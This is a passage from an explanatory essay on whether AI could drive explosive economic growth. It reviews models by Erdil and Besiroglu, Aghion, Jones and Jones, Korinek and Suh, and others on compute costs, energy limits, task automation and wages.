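Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers can lose even if production never runs short of land, because rich owners of capital may outbid them for housing near city centers. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), this depends on whether cheaper production leaves people with more money to compete for goods in fixed supply, and on who owns those goods. Korinek and Stiglitz consider redistribution easier here than in most cases, because a government could tax land to compensate workers without reducing the amount of land.

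Trammell and Korinek point out, as evidence against a hard limit, that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income and that their share is not rising appreciably. If resources were strong complements to capital, their share should have risen as capital accumulated. But inventors may have kept the share low by finding ways to use fewer resources per unit of output. They would have to find such savings much faster in an economy growing by 20 percent a year, so the present share is only weak evidence about that economy.

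Their other reply is that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. Ordinary rock commonly contains low concentrations of the rare-earth metals that electronics need, and miners could extract them with enough energy. But if energy use grew in step with output, it would match the sunlight reaching the surface in about 430 years at 2 percent growth a year, or 47 years at 20 percent.

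Waste heat sets another limit. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, heat from sources such as fusion would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Solar power avoids most of this heat, but after about 60 years demand would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

The heat would do great harm well before water boiled after 67 years. However, Nachtrieb and Smith reach that figure by applying AI's growth rate to all energy use, and AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so boiling would take longer. In their simulation, where only AI's energy demand grows by 15 percent a year, solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100. Explosive growth could therefore run on sunlight for decades, but it could last for centuries only if each unit of output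 needed less and less energy.

### Electricity for computing

Today's shortage of electricity for AI has little to do with how much energy the Earth receives. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, reports that data centers used 17 percent more electricity that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3 percent. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites figures from the insurance broker Howden that show data center demand growing by 19 percent a year and the grid by 2 percent.

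Data centers can grow faster than the grid for a long time because they start from a small share of electricity use. If they use 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and the IEA's two growth rates continue, they will use about 5 percent after ten years.

The immediate problem is connecting data centers to power. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it where it is needed. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, developers wait up to seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS. Developers there care far more about getting power quickly than about its price. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, puts the wait for a transformer at four to five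 years, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom.

Investment can add transformers, power lines and turbines, so none of them is a fixed factor like land. Better use of existing grids would also help. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, storage and data centers, are waiting for connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

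Computing can also grow on a fixed supply of electricity if chips use it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. This kind of progress determines the pace of growth in Korinek and Stiglitz's harder case, and it is currently much faster than the 1 percent in the example. But demand for computing is growing even faster, and more efficient chips don't reduce the energy robots need to move things.

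Despite the surge in investment, the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its outlook for data center electricity use in 2030 close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains.

Delays like these slow growth but don't cause diminishing returns to capital. In the previous section, the economy whose machines each produced 2 units a year grew by 35 percent because owners could put new capital to work at once, as in Hanson's model. Growth would fall to 21 percent if all capital took two years to go from payment to use, to 16 percent if it took four years, and to 12 percent if it took seven.

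## Erdil and Besiroglu: AI workers bought with computing power

On the figures for the United States in the previous section, a machine worker can be worth buying at $850,000. That price is still far too high for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out in 2023 how cheap a machine worker would have to be. In their model, investors buy computing power, and AI systems running on it do people's work. Output is

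Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

where L counts people and AI workers together, K is ordinary capital and A is the level of technology, constant for now. A fraction f of each year's saving buys AI workers at a cost of c each, and the rest buys ordinary capital:

change in L = f × sY/c − δL

change in K = (1 − f) × sY − δK

### Why output becomes proportional to investment

Doubling the number of workers alone raises output by 62 percent, and doubling ordinary capital alone raises it by 23 percent, so each input has diminishing returns. But investors can buy both, and they will buy whichever earns more. One more dollar of AI workers adds 0.7Y/(cL) to yearly output, and one more dollar of ordinary capital adds 0.3Y/K. Once AI workers far outnumber people, these returns are equal when AI workers make up 70 percent of the value of the total stock. Call that value V. Then L = 0.7V/c and K = 0.3V, so

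Y = A (0.7V/c)^0.7 (0.3V)^0.3 = 0.54 × A × c^(−0.7) × V.

Since the exponents add up to one, this is an AK economy, which grows at the rate

0.54 × A × s × c^(−0.7) − δ.

Doubling c multiplies the first term by 2^(−0.7), or 0.62, which cuts growth before depreciation by 38 percent. The fall is less than half because the price of ordinary capital stays the same.

To find A, Erdil and Besiroglu use the US economy of 2019, in which 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion. Leaving out depreciation, they find that growth reaches 30 percent a year if

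c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

They estimate c at about $15,000, which means the economy has to save 20 percent of its output. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

At this price, each dollar of the total stock produces $1.51 a year. In 2019, each dollar of US capital produced $0.29 and required human workers. Output per dollar is higher in the model because each worker has much less equipment. An American worker had $389,000 of capital in 2019, while an AI worker has $6,400 in the model's long run. With so little capital per worker, one more worker adds about $23,000 a year to output instead of $78,000, so people who compete with AI workers would earn less than a third of what they did before.

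The change cuts equipment per worker by a factor of 60, so no economy on record gives much guidance about it. The formula also assumes a capital–labor elasticity of one. With the same starting point and 20 percent saving, an elasticity of 0.5 would give growth of 11 percent instead of 30. Even if AI workers were free, growth could then reach only 19 percent, because ordinary equipment would run short.

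### Testing the $15,000

The price depends on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, in a 2020 report, was 10^15 operations a second. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an Nvidia H100, then the leading AI chip, costs $30,000 and does 4 × 10^15 operations a second, of which 40 percent is useful work. One chip can then run 1.6 AI workers at nearly $19,000 each, and rounding lowers this to $15,000.

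If the brain needs around 10^16 operations a second, as Carlsmith's higher estimates suggest, an AI worker costs $150,000 and 30 percent growth requires people to save all their output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely if the brain needs that much and chips stay at 2023 prices. But they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would bring the cost of a worker back to $15,000 in about eight years. If the price kept falling, growth would also become double-exponential instead of exponential.

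Both figures apply only to software that uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Early AI workers may need far more computing power than this, though later ones could need less because developers can copy the best system any number of times and keep improving it past human level.

A data center costs more than its chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data center at $35 billion, for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100, or $31,000 per AI worker. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity at New Carlisle would add about $4,000 per H100, much less than the $30,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu allow in a footnote.

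AI workers are cheaper when working hours are taken into account. The calculated cost covers running a brain all year, or 8,760 hours, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. An AI worker that never stops could therefore do the work of more than four full-time employees.

Depreciation matters more, though Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as negligible next to 30 percent growth. They note that the required saving rate doubles to 40 percent if the stock loses 30 percent a year. In a footnote on chip prices, they assume the chips run for three years. If a third of the chips and 5 percent of ordinary capital wore out each year, the economy would lose a quarter of its total capital stock. The true depreciation rate could be lower, because chips that only lose resale value keep working.

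The estimate also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot such as a spot welder, and expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them. The table assumes a saving rate of 20 percent and adds these changes one at a time. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Cost of replacing one person | Growth without depreciation | Growth if a quarter of the stock wears out each year |
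| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original estimate | $15,000 | 30% | 5% |
| Full cost of a data center | $31,000 | 18% | none |
| AI workers run day and night | $7,100 | 51% | 26% |
| Half of them need a $100,000 robot | $18,600 | 26% | 1% |
| A brain needs 10^16 operations a second | $82,800 | 9% | none |

The last column is probably too pessimistic in the rows with robots, which should outlast chips. Even so, reasonable changes to the inputs move the result from explosive growth to none. Erdil and Besiroglu say they do not strongly endorse the calculation, but they take it as evidence that explosive growth is not unlikely, because the model produces it without any technical progress.

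### Buying chips by the hundred million

All these prices assume that investors can buy any number of chips without driving up the price, a simplification that Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge. It matters most at the beginning, when AI workers at $15,000 would earn about 60 times the return on ordinary capital, so investors would put all their saving into them. Output would more than double in the first year, and the United States alone would buy over 400 million AI workers.

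At 1.6 workers per chip, that is about 270 million H100s. In January 2026, the world had AI computing power equal to just over 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Buyers would bid up the price of chips long before they had 270 million, which would slow growth.

But the supply is growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 270 million H100 equivalents in a little over three years. Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents. In November, Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times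 as much agent work as a year before.

Growth of 150 percent a year in computing power is not evidence that the whole economy could grow by 30 percent. Computing can grow that fast while it takes a small share of all investment, because companies can divert money from other uses. In the model, computing already takes 70 percent of saving. Some of the largest buyers are also reaching the limits of what they can fund from their own income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow that year.

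Erdil and Besiroglu look to China for evidence of how fast an economy can build up its capital. China sustained economic growth of around 10 percent a year and peaked at about 15 percent. They think twice that peak rate is feasible, since AI workers could help build the new capital.

### What AI work costs in 2026

The prices customers already pay for AI agents provide a check that does not depend on the brain. In 2026, GitHub used agents to rewrite the program that runs its Copilot coding assistant, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that the project would not have been affordable before such agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), he said the rewrite took about $120,000 in AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once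 have needed a year or two.

If that team had five people, the AI bill is $12,000 to $24,000 per person-year of work. This is a rental price, while c is a purchase price. Three years' rent is $36,000 to $72,000, which is the most the hardware could have cost if customers' payments covered it. With 20 percent saving, those prices give growth of 10 to 16 percent before depreciation. So the observed price is within a factor of five of the original estimate.

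The comparison makes the agents look somewhat more capable than they are. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other software. Rewriting also suits agents unusually well, as Engineer's Codex explains, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Software written from scratch has no earlier version to check against.

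The same advantage helped in a second case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, a job he thought would take a small team a year. A test suite with a million checks caught many mistakes. Sumner spent most of those days monitoring the agents and correcting how they worked. He works at Anthropic, which made the AI model the agents used.

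These prices are for particular jobs done under human direction. No one yet sells a complete replacement for an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Once AI can do a job, though, the price tends to fall very quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even the slowest of these rates would cut a $72,000 cost to $8,000 in a year. If such declines continue, jobs that AI cannot yet do, or that need a robot, will delay explosive growth much more than the cost of computing will.

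### When AI workers also produce ideas

So far technology has stayed constant, and growth has been exponential at best. If AI workers can do research as well, investment also buys better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this with two equations:

Y = A × (accumulable inputs)^d

growth rate of A = constant × (research spending)^λ / A^φ

The exponent d measures the returns to capital, which here includes AI workers. If people increase everything they can invest in by 1 percent, output rises by d percent. The parameter λ measures how much faster technology advances when research spending rises, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves.

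Suppose technology grows at a steady rate. The top of the fraction must then grow as fast as the bottom, so A grows λ/φ times as fast as research spending. Call this ratio r, the returns to research. If people spend constant shares of output on research and on other investment, research spending and the accumulable inputs both grow as fast as output in the long run. Adding the two contributions gives

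growth of Y = (r + d) × growth of Y.

Steady growth is therefore possible only if r + d equals one. If the sum is smaller, an extra 1 percent of output funds research and capital that raise output by less than 1 percent, and the effect fades with each round of investment. If the sum is larger, each round raises output by more than the last, and growth is hyperbolic.

Erdil and Besiroglu take r from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that ideas are getting harder to find. For the US economy, r is about 0.32. Without AI workers, investment adds only ordinary capital, so d is 0.3 and r + d is 0.62. With AI workers, d rises to 1 and r + d rises to 1.32.

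The condition still holds if d is as low as 0.68, so fixed inputs such as land or energy could account for almost a third of all income without preventing acceleration. Their share could rise above that level if they are hard to replace.

In earlier history, population growth may have played the role that AI workers play in this model. When output rose, more people survived, and some of them had new ideas that raised output further. This feedback would explain why growth sped up over the centuries, and why it stopped speeding up once richer families began having fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu find this account fairly convincing, but give some weight to rival explanations based on institutions.

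The condition does not determine how soon growth would accelerate. Suppose that doubling research spending doubles the pace of technical progress, so λ is 1 and φ is about 3.1. Their equations then imply that the growth rate rises roughly with the fourth root of output. An economy growing by 5 percent a year would take about 70 years to reach 30 percent growth, when its output would be about 1,600 times larger. Output would become infinite 14 years later. Explosive growth within a decade or two of the first AI workers would therefore have to come mainly from their low price, or from research returns well above 0.32.

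That figure also comes from research done by people, whose numbers rose slowly. It may not hold if the research workforce multiplies within a few years, which has begun to look possible. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This measures how much AI work goes into research, and the number of useful ideas produced could be growing much more slowly.

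The economy would still grow with lower returns to research. If d is 1, growth accelerates for any r above zero, and with no returns to research at all, the economy grows steadily, as in the cost model. Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections, including regulation and slow automation. They judge that if AI able to do most or all work arrives this century, explosive growth by the end of the century is about as likely as not, which they define as a probability between 33 and 66 percent.

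### A larger economy or richer people

If the world's population doubled and technology stayed the same, total output might double without output per person rising. AI workers resemble extra people, except that output statistics may not count what they consume. For measured output to rise a hundredfold, people would have to consume a hundred times as much or invest the extra output in further production, and they may not want a hundred times as much of what exists today.

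Erdil and Besiroglu think there is some truth in this, and they expect it to make explosive growth significantly harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they reply that existing technology leaves a lot of room for growth. In most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by a hundred or more, without any new products.

Apart from scarce goods such as city-center housing, much of what the wealthiest people buy is the time of private teachers, doctors, cooks and drivers. AI workers could provide these services if customers accept them. But if output grows 30 percent a year, it multiplies by a hundred in 18 years. After that, consumption could keep growing only with products nobody has invented yet.

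## Aghion, Jones and Jones: automating tasks until none or few are left

The AI workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's model can do any job from the day investors buy them. So far, though, machines have taken over work task by task, and people may keep some of it for a very long time. In their 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones work out what happens to growth when machines can do most, nearly all, or all tasks.

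### Zeira's model and the twentieth century

The chapter starts from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, machines can do a share β, and one unit of capital does as much of a task as one worker. In the chapter's simple version, the task elasticity is one, which means that firms spend the same share of their budget on each task whatever it costs. Machines then earn a share β of all income, and output is

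Y = A K^β L^(1−β).

This is the Cobb–Douglas function from earlier sections, except that the exponent on capital is now the automated share of tasks. If technology (A) improves at a rate g, output per person grows in the long run at the rate

g / (1 − β)

because each improvement also pays for more machines, as in the example with land. With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of all tasks, 2 percent when they do half, and 10 percent when they do nine tenths. Every advance in automation therefore raises growth permanently.

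In the United States, growth and the capital share both stayed roughly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though machines took over a great deal of work, which by this reasoning should have raised both. Economists call this stability the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described it.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, offer one solution, in which β stays constant because people find new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues offer another, in which β approaches one and growth is still steady.

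### Why automation works like better labor

Their main change to Zeira's model is to set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is A divided by the average of 1/X over all tasks, where X is the amount of each task done. A task done in very small amounts has a large 1/X, which reduces total output.

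Machines divide their effort equally among the automated tasks, which get K/β each. People do the same with the remaining tasks, which get L/(1 − β) each. Averaging over both groups gives

Y = A / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L).

(The printed chapter contains several errors, some of which Trammell found, and Charles Jones has posted a corrected copy.)

The economy thus produces as much as if it had K/β² machines and L/(1 − β)² workers in a model without tasks. If automation raises β from one third to two thirds, the effective number of workers quadruples from 2.25L to 9L, and the effective number of machines falls to a quarter of what it was, from 9K to 2.25K.

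Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, since one would expect automation to resemble an improvement in machines. It happens because people who hand over half their tasks can spend twice as long on each of the others, and only half as many tasks are short of labor. Meanwhile, the same stock of machines has to cover twice as many tasks. If the task elasticity were above one, automation would work like an improvement in machines.

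Spreading machines over more tasks raises output only while each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labor. The table shows an economy with eight units of capital, one worker and A = 1.

| Automated share of tasks | Output | Wage | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 2.2 | 2.1 | 97% |
| Two thirds | 6.0 | 4.0 | 67% |
| Four fifths | 8.3 | 2.8 | 33% |
| Eight ninths | 9.0 | 1.0 | 11% |
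| All | 9.0 | 1.0 | 11% |

Output almost triples from the first row to the second, with no new machines. Doubling the number of machines in the first row would raise output by less than 2 percent, because the human tasks limit output.

In *Modeling Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo object to describing automation as a technology that simply makes capital or labor more productive. They argue that when machines take over tasks, the labor share always falls and wages can fall too. Both happen in the table. The comparison with better labor is algebraically correct, but it leaves out the loss of effective machines, which hurts workers once machines are no longer plentiful.

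### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Let x be the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If x is 1 percent, people's share of tasks halves about every 70 years but never reaches zero. The effective number of workers, L/(1 − β)², then grows by 2 percent a year. For other task elasticities, it grows at the rate

x / (1 − task elasticity).

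From here on, the economy behaves like a Solow economy in which workers become 2 percent more productive every year. Capital accumulates until both it and output grow at 2 percent a year. Growth is steady even though A never changes and automation is the only technical progress.

The capital share follows from the investment equation. With a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, saving has to replace worn-out capital and enlarge the stock by 2 percent a year. So 0.20Y = 0.07K, and the ratio of output to capital is 0.35. Capital's share of income is β²Y/(AK). With A = 1 and β close to one, that is about 35 percent, leaving about 65 percent for labor.

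Workers keep this share while they do less and less of the work. After about 460 years, they do 1 percent of all tasks. Firms then spend about 190 times as much on the average human task as on the average automated one.

This is the Baumol effect. Output of the automated tasks has become so plentiful and cheap that people spend little on it and spend more on the tasks that still need workers. Farming and much of manufacturing became smaller shares of the economy in this way as machines took over. The capital share stays up only because machines keep entering new sectors.

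Aghion and colleagues admit that it is extreme to assume that automation is the only technical progress. Farmers, for example, replaced plows with tractors and then bought better tractors. Suppose A also improves by 1 percent a year in the example. Growth rises to 3 percent, but the capital share halves about every 70 years, because spending moves away from tasks that machines do ever more cheaply. Automation would have to speed up to keep the share constant. In a simulation where it speeds up just enough to do this for 150 years, and A improves by 2 percent a year, growth accelerates throughout.

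They also simulate 30-year periods of automation separated by 30-year pauses, which can produce a high capital share together with slow growth, as in the recent United States. Trammell thinks this addition was unnecessary. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of published reviews of the chapter, he considers the simpler model's slowly rising capital share a strength, because the capital share has risen over the long run and, in the model, this can happen while capital and labor remain complements.

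### The last tasks, and how fast they go

If machines can do every task, nothing is left to hold them back. Output is Y = AK, and it grows at the rate

g + sA − δ.

With A = 1 and the same saving and depreciation rates, growth is 15 percent a year without further technical progress. If A keeps improving, growth is double-exponential, as in the first section's AK example. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion. (Their Type II is a finite-time singularity, which automated research can produce.)

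So the same economy grows by 2 percent a year if a few tasks always remain and by 15 percent or more if none do. If automation is fast enough, however, the economy becomes AK even though people always have some tasks left. Aghion, Jones and Jones show this in a footnote, where they thank Restrepo for the result.

To see why, compare how fast the two effective inputs can grow. When nearly all tasks are automated, a unit of capital can produce at most A, so capital can grow by at most sA − δ a year. The effective number of workers grows by x/(1 − task elasticity). If effective workers multiply faster than capital possibly can, labor stops being the scarce input. Output per unit of capital then rises to A, just as under full automation. Rearranging, this happens when

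x > (1 − task elasticity) × (sA − δ).

With the numbers used so far, the threshold is 0.5 × 15, or 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year. At that pace, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks in about nine years. Steady growth of 2 percent required automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, so automation would have to be 7.5 times as fast.

The economy does not change abruptly at the threshold. When x is 7 percent, the economy grows by 14 percent a year and the labor share approaches 5 percent. When x is 8 percent, growth is 15 percent and the labor share falls toward zero, but by only about a hundredth of its value each year. Above the threshold, faster automation does not raise long-run growth any further, because the supply of machines limits it. Trammell and Korinek note that it then makes more sense to look for ways to build machines faster.

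The threshold is higher when tasks are more complementary. It is 3 percent a year if the task elasticity is 0.8 and 12 percent if it is 0.2. This is because a few slow tasks can then hold back the others more, so people's remaining tasks have to be automated faster.

But technical progress makes the last tasks matter again. Suppose x stays at 10 percent, which is above the threshold, and A improves by 1 percent a year. As machines get better, capital multiplies faster. After about 22 years, it can grow faster than effective labor, which grows by 20 percent a year, so workers eventually become scarce again. Growth eventually settles at 21 percent a year, the sum of 20 percent from effective labor and 1 percent from technology. That is still extraordinarily fast, but it doesn't accelerate forever as it does under full automation. If machines keep improving, the need for workers eventually limits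 growth at any constant x.

The economist Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, objects to the constant saving rate. In models he has worked on, automation moves income from young savers to retirees who spend it, which can reduce saving enough to lower output. In the example, lower saving would make it easier for the economy to become AK, because automation would have less capital accumulation to overtake, but the economy would also gain less from it. A fall in the saving rate from 20 to 10 percent would lower the threshold from 7.5 to 2.5 percent and cut the growth of an AK economy from 15 to 5 percent. A fall to 5 percent would end that growth.

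### When automation outruns capital

Just above the threshold, people still do only the tasks that machines cannot. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) take the same kind of model further, to a point where people go back to doing tasks that have been automated.

The last two rows of the table with eight machines and one worker show how this happens. When machines can do eight ninths of all tasks, each task gets the same input, whether from machines or people. If machines could do still more tasks, spreading them further would leave each automated task with less input than each human task. Firms therefore put some workers on tasks that machines can also do, and output becomes

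Y = A(K + L).

One more worker now adds as much as one more machine, so the two are perfect substitutes at the margin and earn the same. This holds however hard it is to replace one task with another, because people and machines are working on the same tasks. The wage in the table has fallen from 4 to 1, even though a ninth of all tasks still need a person.

Capital accumulation can lift wages out of this state. With 80 units of capital instead of eight, workers would be scarce again until machines could do 80 out of 81 tasks. Wages therefore depend on a race. To keep people and machines interchangeable, automation has to outrun capital permanently, and Korinek and Suh prove that it does so when

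x > sA − δ.

In the example, this second threshold is 15 percent of the remaining tasks a year. The table gives long-run results for different speeds of automation, with A = 1, a saving rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and a task elasticity of 0.5.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 65% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
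| 7% | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Workers gain from faster automation up to the first threshold. Between the two thresholds they lose from it, although their wages still rise quickly. (Korinek and Suh write that the labor share converges to one in this middle range, but that appears to be a slip, since output grows faster than wages in their own equations.) Wages stop growing only above the second threshold.

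Their simulations use somewhat different numbers, so the thresholds are 9 and 18 percent. When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent and wages grow almost as fast. When machines become able to do all tasks within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth climbs to 18 percent. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

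In another simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of the work and then take over the rest slowly. Wages collapse as before, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again. A sudden fall in wages would thus be poor evidence that people had become permanently replaceable. How far wages fall in any of these cases is uncertain because, as Trammell explained earlier, data on today's economy do not determine the wage under perfect substitution.

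Without other technical progress, a fixed input such as land limits how much capital can accumulate, so any automation that continues will eventually overtake capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulate this case by giving a fixed input such as minerals 10 percent of income. With automation at only 1 percent a year, wages peak after about ten years and people become interchangeable with machines after 25. If A also improved by 1 percent a year, output and capital would keep growing by about 2.8 percent a year, which is enough to stay ahead of automation, and wages would keep rising.

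### How hard the remaining tasks are

So far x has been an assumption. Korinek and Suh derive it from how difficult human tasks are for machines, which they measure by the computing each task requires. Adding a column of numbers takes very little computing, and walking over rough ground takes a lot, though people find it easy. Machines can do every task up to some level of difficulty, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves.

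The automation rate then depends on how many tasks lie at each level. If tasks follow a Pareto distribution, every tenfold rise in the level brings the same fraction of the remaining tasks within reach. The automation rate is then constant, and harder tasks always remain.

Suppose the level rises 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024. A tenfold rise would then take two and a half years.

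- If it brings 2.5 percent of the remaining tasks within reach, automation runs at 1 percent a year and growth is the familiar 2 percent.
- If it brings 17 percent, automation reaches the 7.5 percent threshold and the economy becomes AK.
- If it brings 31 percent, automation runs at 15 percent a year and wages stop growing.

If the tail is thinner, with fewer very hard tasks, each tenfold rise brings a larger fraction within reach than the one before. Automation then speeds up until it passes both thresholds, and wages collapse even though some human tasks always remain. If difficulty has an upper limit, machines can do every task by a definite date, and wages then fall to what a machine earns, however much people save.

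Korinek and Suh have good reason to expect a limit on how hard tasks can get, because the brain does a finite amount of computing. They counter that society may refuse to automate some work, such as that of priests, judges or lawmakers, even if machines could do it. The limit may also be so far off that the economy behaves for a long time as though there were none. Nobody has measured how many tasks lie near the limit, so the model shows what different beliefs about task difficulty imply for wages and growth, but not which beliefs are right. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, have since worked out scenarios up to 2030. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

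### Automation from accumulated data

Computing power may not be what holds automation back. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia assume instead that machines learn each task from data, and that doing a task produces the data. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to

(data on that task)^η

where η lies between zero and one, so each further piece of data helps less. Firms automate a task once machines do it more cheaply than people. The automation rate is therefore a result of the model and no longer an assumption.

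When tasks are complements, the economy always moves toward full automation, again because of the Baumol effect. If machines only got better at the tasks they already did, their output would become so cheap relative to labor that firms would start using them for other tasks.

But with a fixed stock of capital, the last part of this process is very slow. The share of tasks that people do shrinks in proportion to

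time^(−η/(1−η)).

In the paper's numerical examples, η is 0.2, which makes the exponent −1/4. Halving the human share of tasks then takes 15 times as long as the process has already run. If people still did a tenth of all tasks after 20 years, they would do a twentieth after 320. Machines could do many of the tasks people still do, but people do them more cheaply. The automation rate keeps falling toward zero.

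Capital accumulation turns this into the finite-time singularity mentioned in the first section. Once machines do nearly everything, output is close to AK, and A now depends on how much the economy has produced so far. With η at 0.2, ten times as much data makes machines 58 percent more productive. If A starts at 1, this raises the growth rate of the capital stock from 15 to 27 percent a year, so the next tenfold increase in data comes sooner.

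Wages still stagnate. Better machines make workers more valuable but also push them into fewer tasks, and in the long run the two effects cancel exactly. People who do the remaining tasks produce the data that machines use to learn those tasks. When tasks are complementary, this is worse for workers in the long run, because the economy produces more of the tasks that machines have not yet learned.

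The explosive result depends heavily on the assumption that productivity keeps rising with data, however much there is. Farboodi, Koh and Xia base this on the regular decline in language models' errors as training data grow. To link errors to economic value, they assume that halving a machine's errors always multiplies its value by a fixed factor, such as two. They themselves call this assumption substantial, and it is doubtful for many tasks. Once a program makes almost no bookkeeping mistakes, halving the remaining ones barely raises a firm's output. If productivity leveled off, A would too, and growth would be exponential at best.

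### New tasks for people

All these models keep the list of tasks fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that the list has never been fixed, because technical progress has kept creating new kinds of work, such as web development and data science. In their model, researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones in which people have the advantage over machines.

The profit motive then tends to keep automation and the invention of new tasks in balance. Automation makes labor cheaper relative to capital, so firms gain less from automating the next task and more from inventing tasks that use people. If the balance holds, the automated share of tasks, the growth rate and the labor share all stay constant. This would explain the Kaldor facts about as well as the Baumol effect does.

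In the task model, new tasks slow the rate at which human work disappears. Suppose that each year machines take over 10 percent of human tasks, while new human tasks equal to 4 percent of the human total replace tasks that machines used to do. The net automation rate is 6 percent, so the economy stays below the 7.5 percent threshold it would otherwise have passed. New tasks can therefore prevent an AK economy even if they are added more slowly than machines take over existing ones.

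In a summary of their paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo say there is no guarantee that the incentive is strong enough for new tasks to keep pace with automation. In their model, firms automate everything if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. According to the argument about AI, the cost of machine workers will fall a lot, so the model supports the objection only if that fall doesn't happen or doesn't go far enough.

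Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that have all of them can also do any task people might invent. Many new jobs are less new than they look, since most office professions could be described as specialized versions of a scribe or a philosopher. Korinek and Suh make the same point about prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding on a goal, drafting, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI.

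The reply is convincing for machines that match people in every ability at a competitive price. It is less convincing for the years before such machines exist, as Trammell and Korinek partly concede. They warn that researchers who measure how quickly AI masters the tasks in today's job catalogs may underestimate how far off such machines are, because new and often more complex tasks keep being added.

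How long people would keep a new task depends on how machines learn it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia expect people to do better at first, because they need far fewer examples than AI systems do. If a new task has little in common with older ones, the first workers to do it also create the data that machines need, and they keep the task until there is enough. Machines could take over a new task soon after it appears if it resembles tasks they have already learned, because the existing data may suffice.

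## Jones and Tonetti: growth when some tasks still need people

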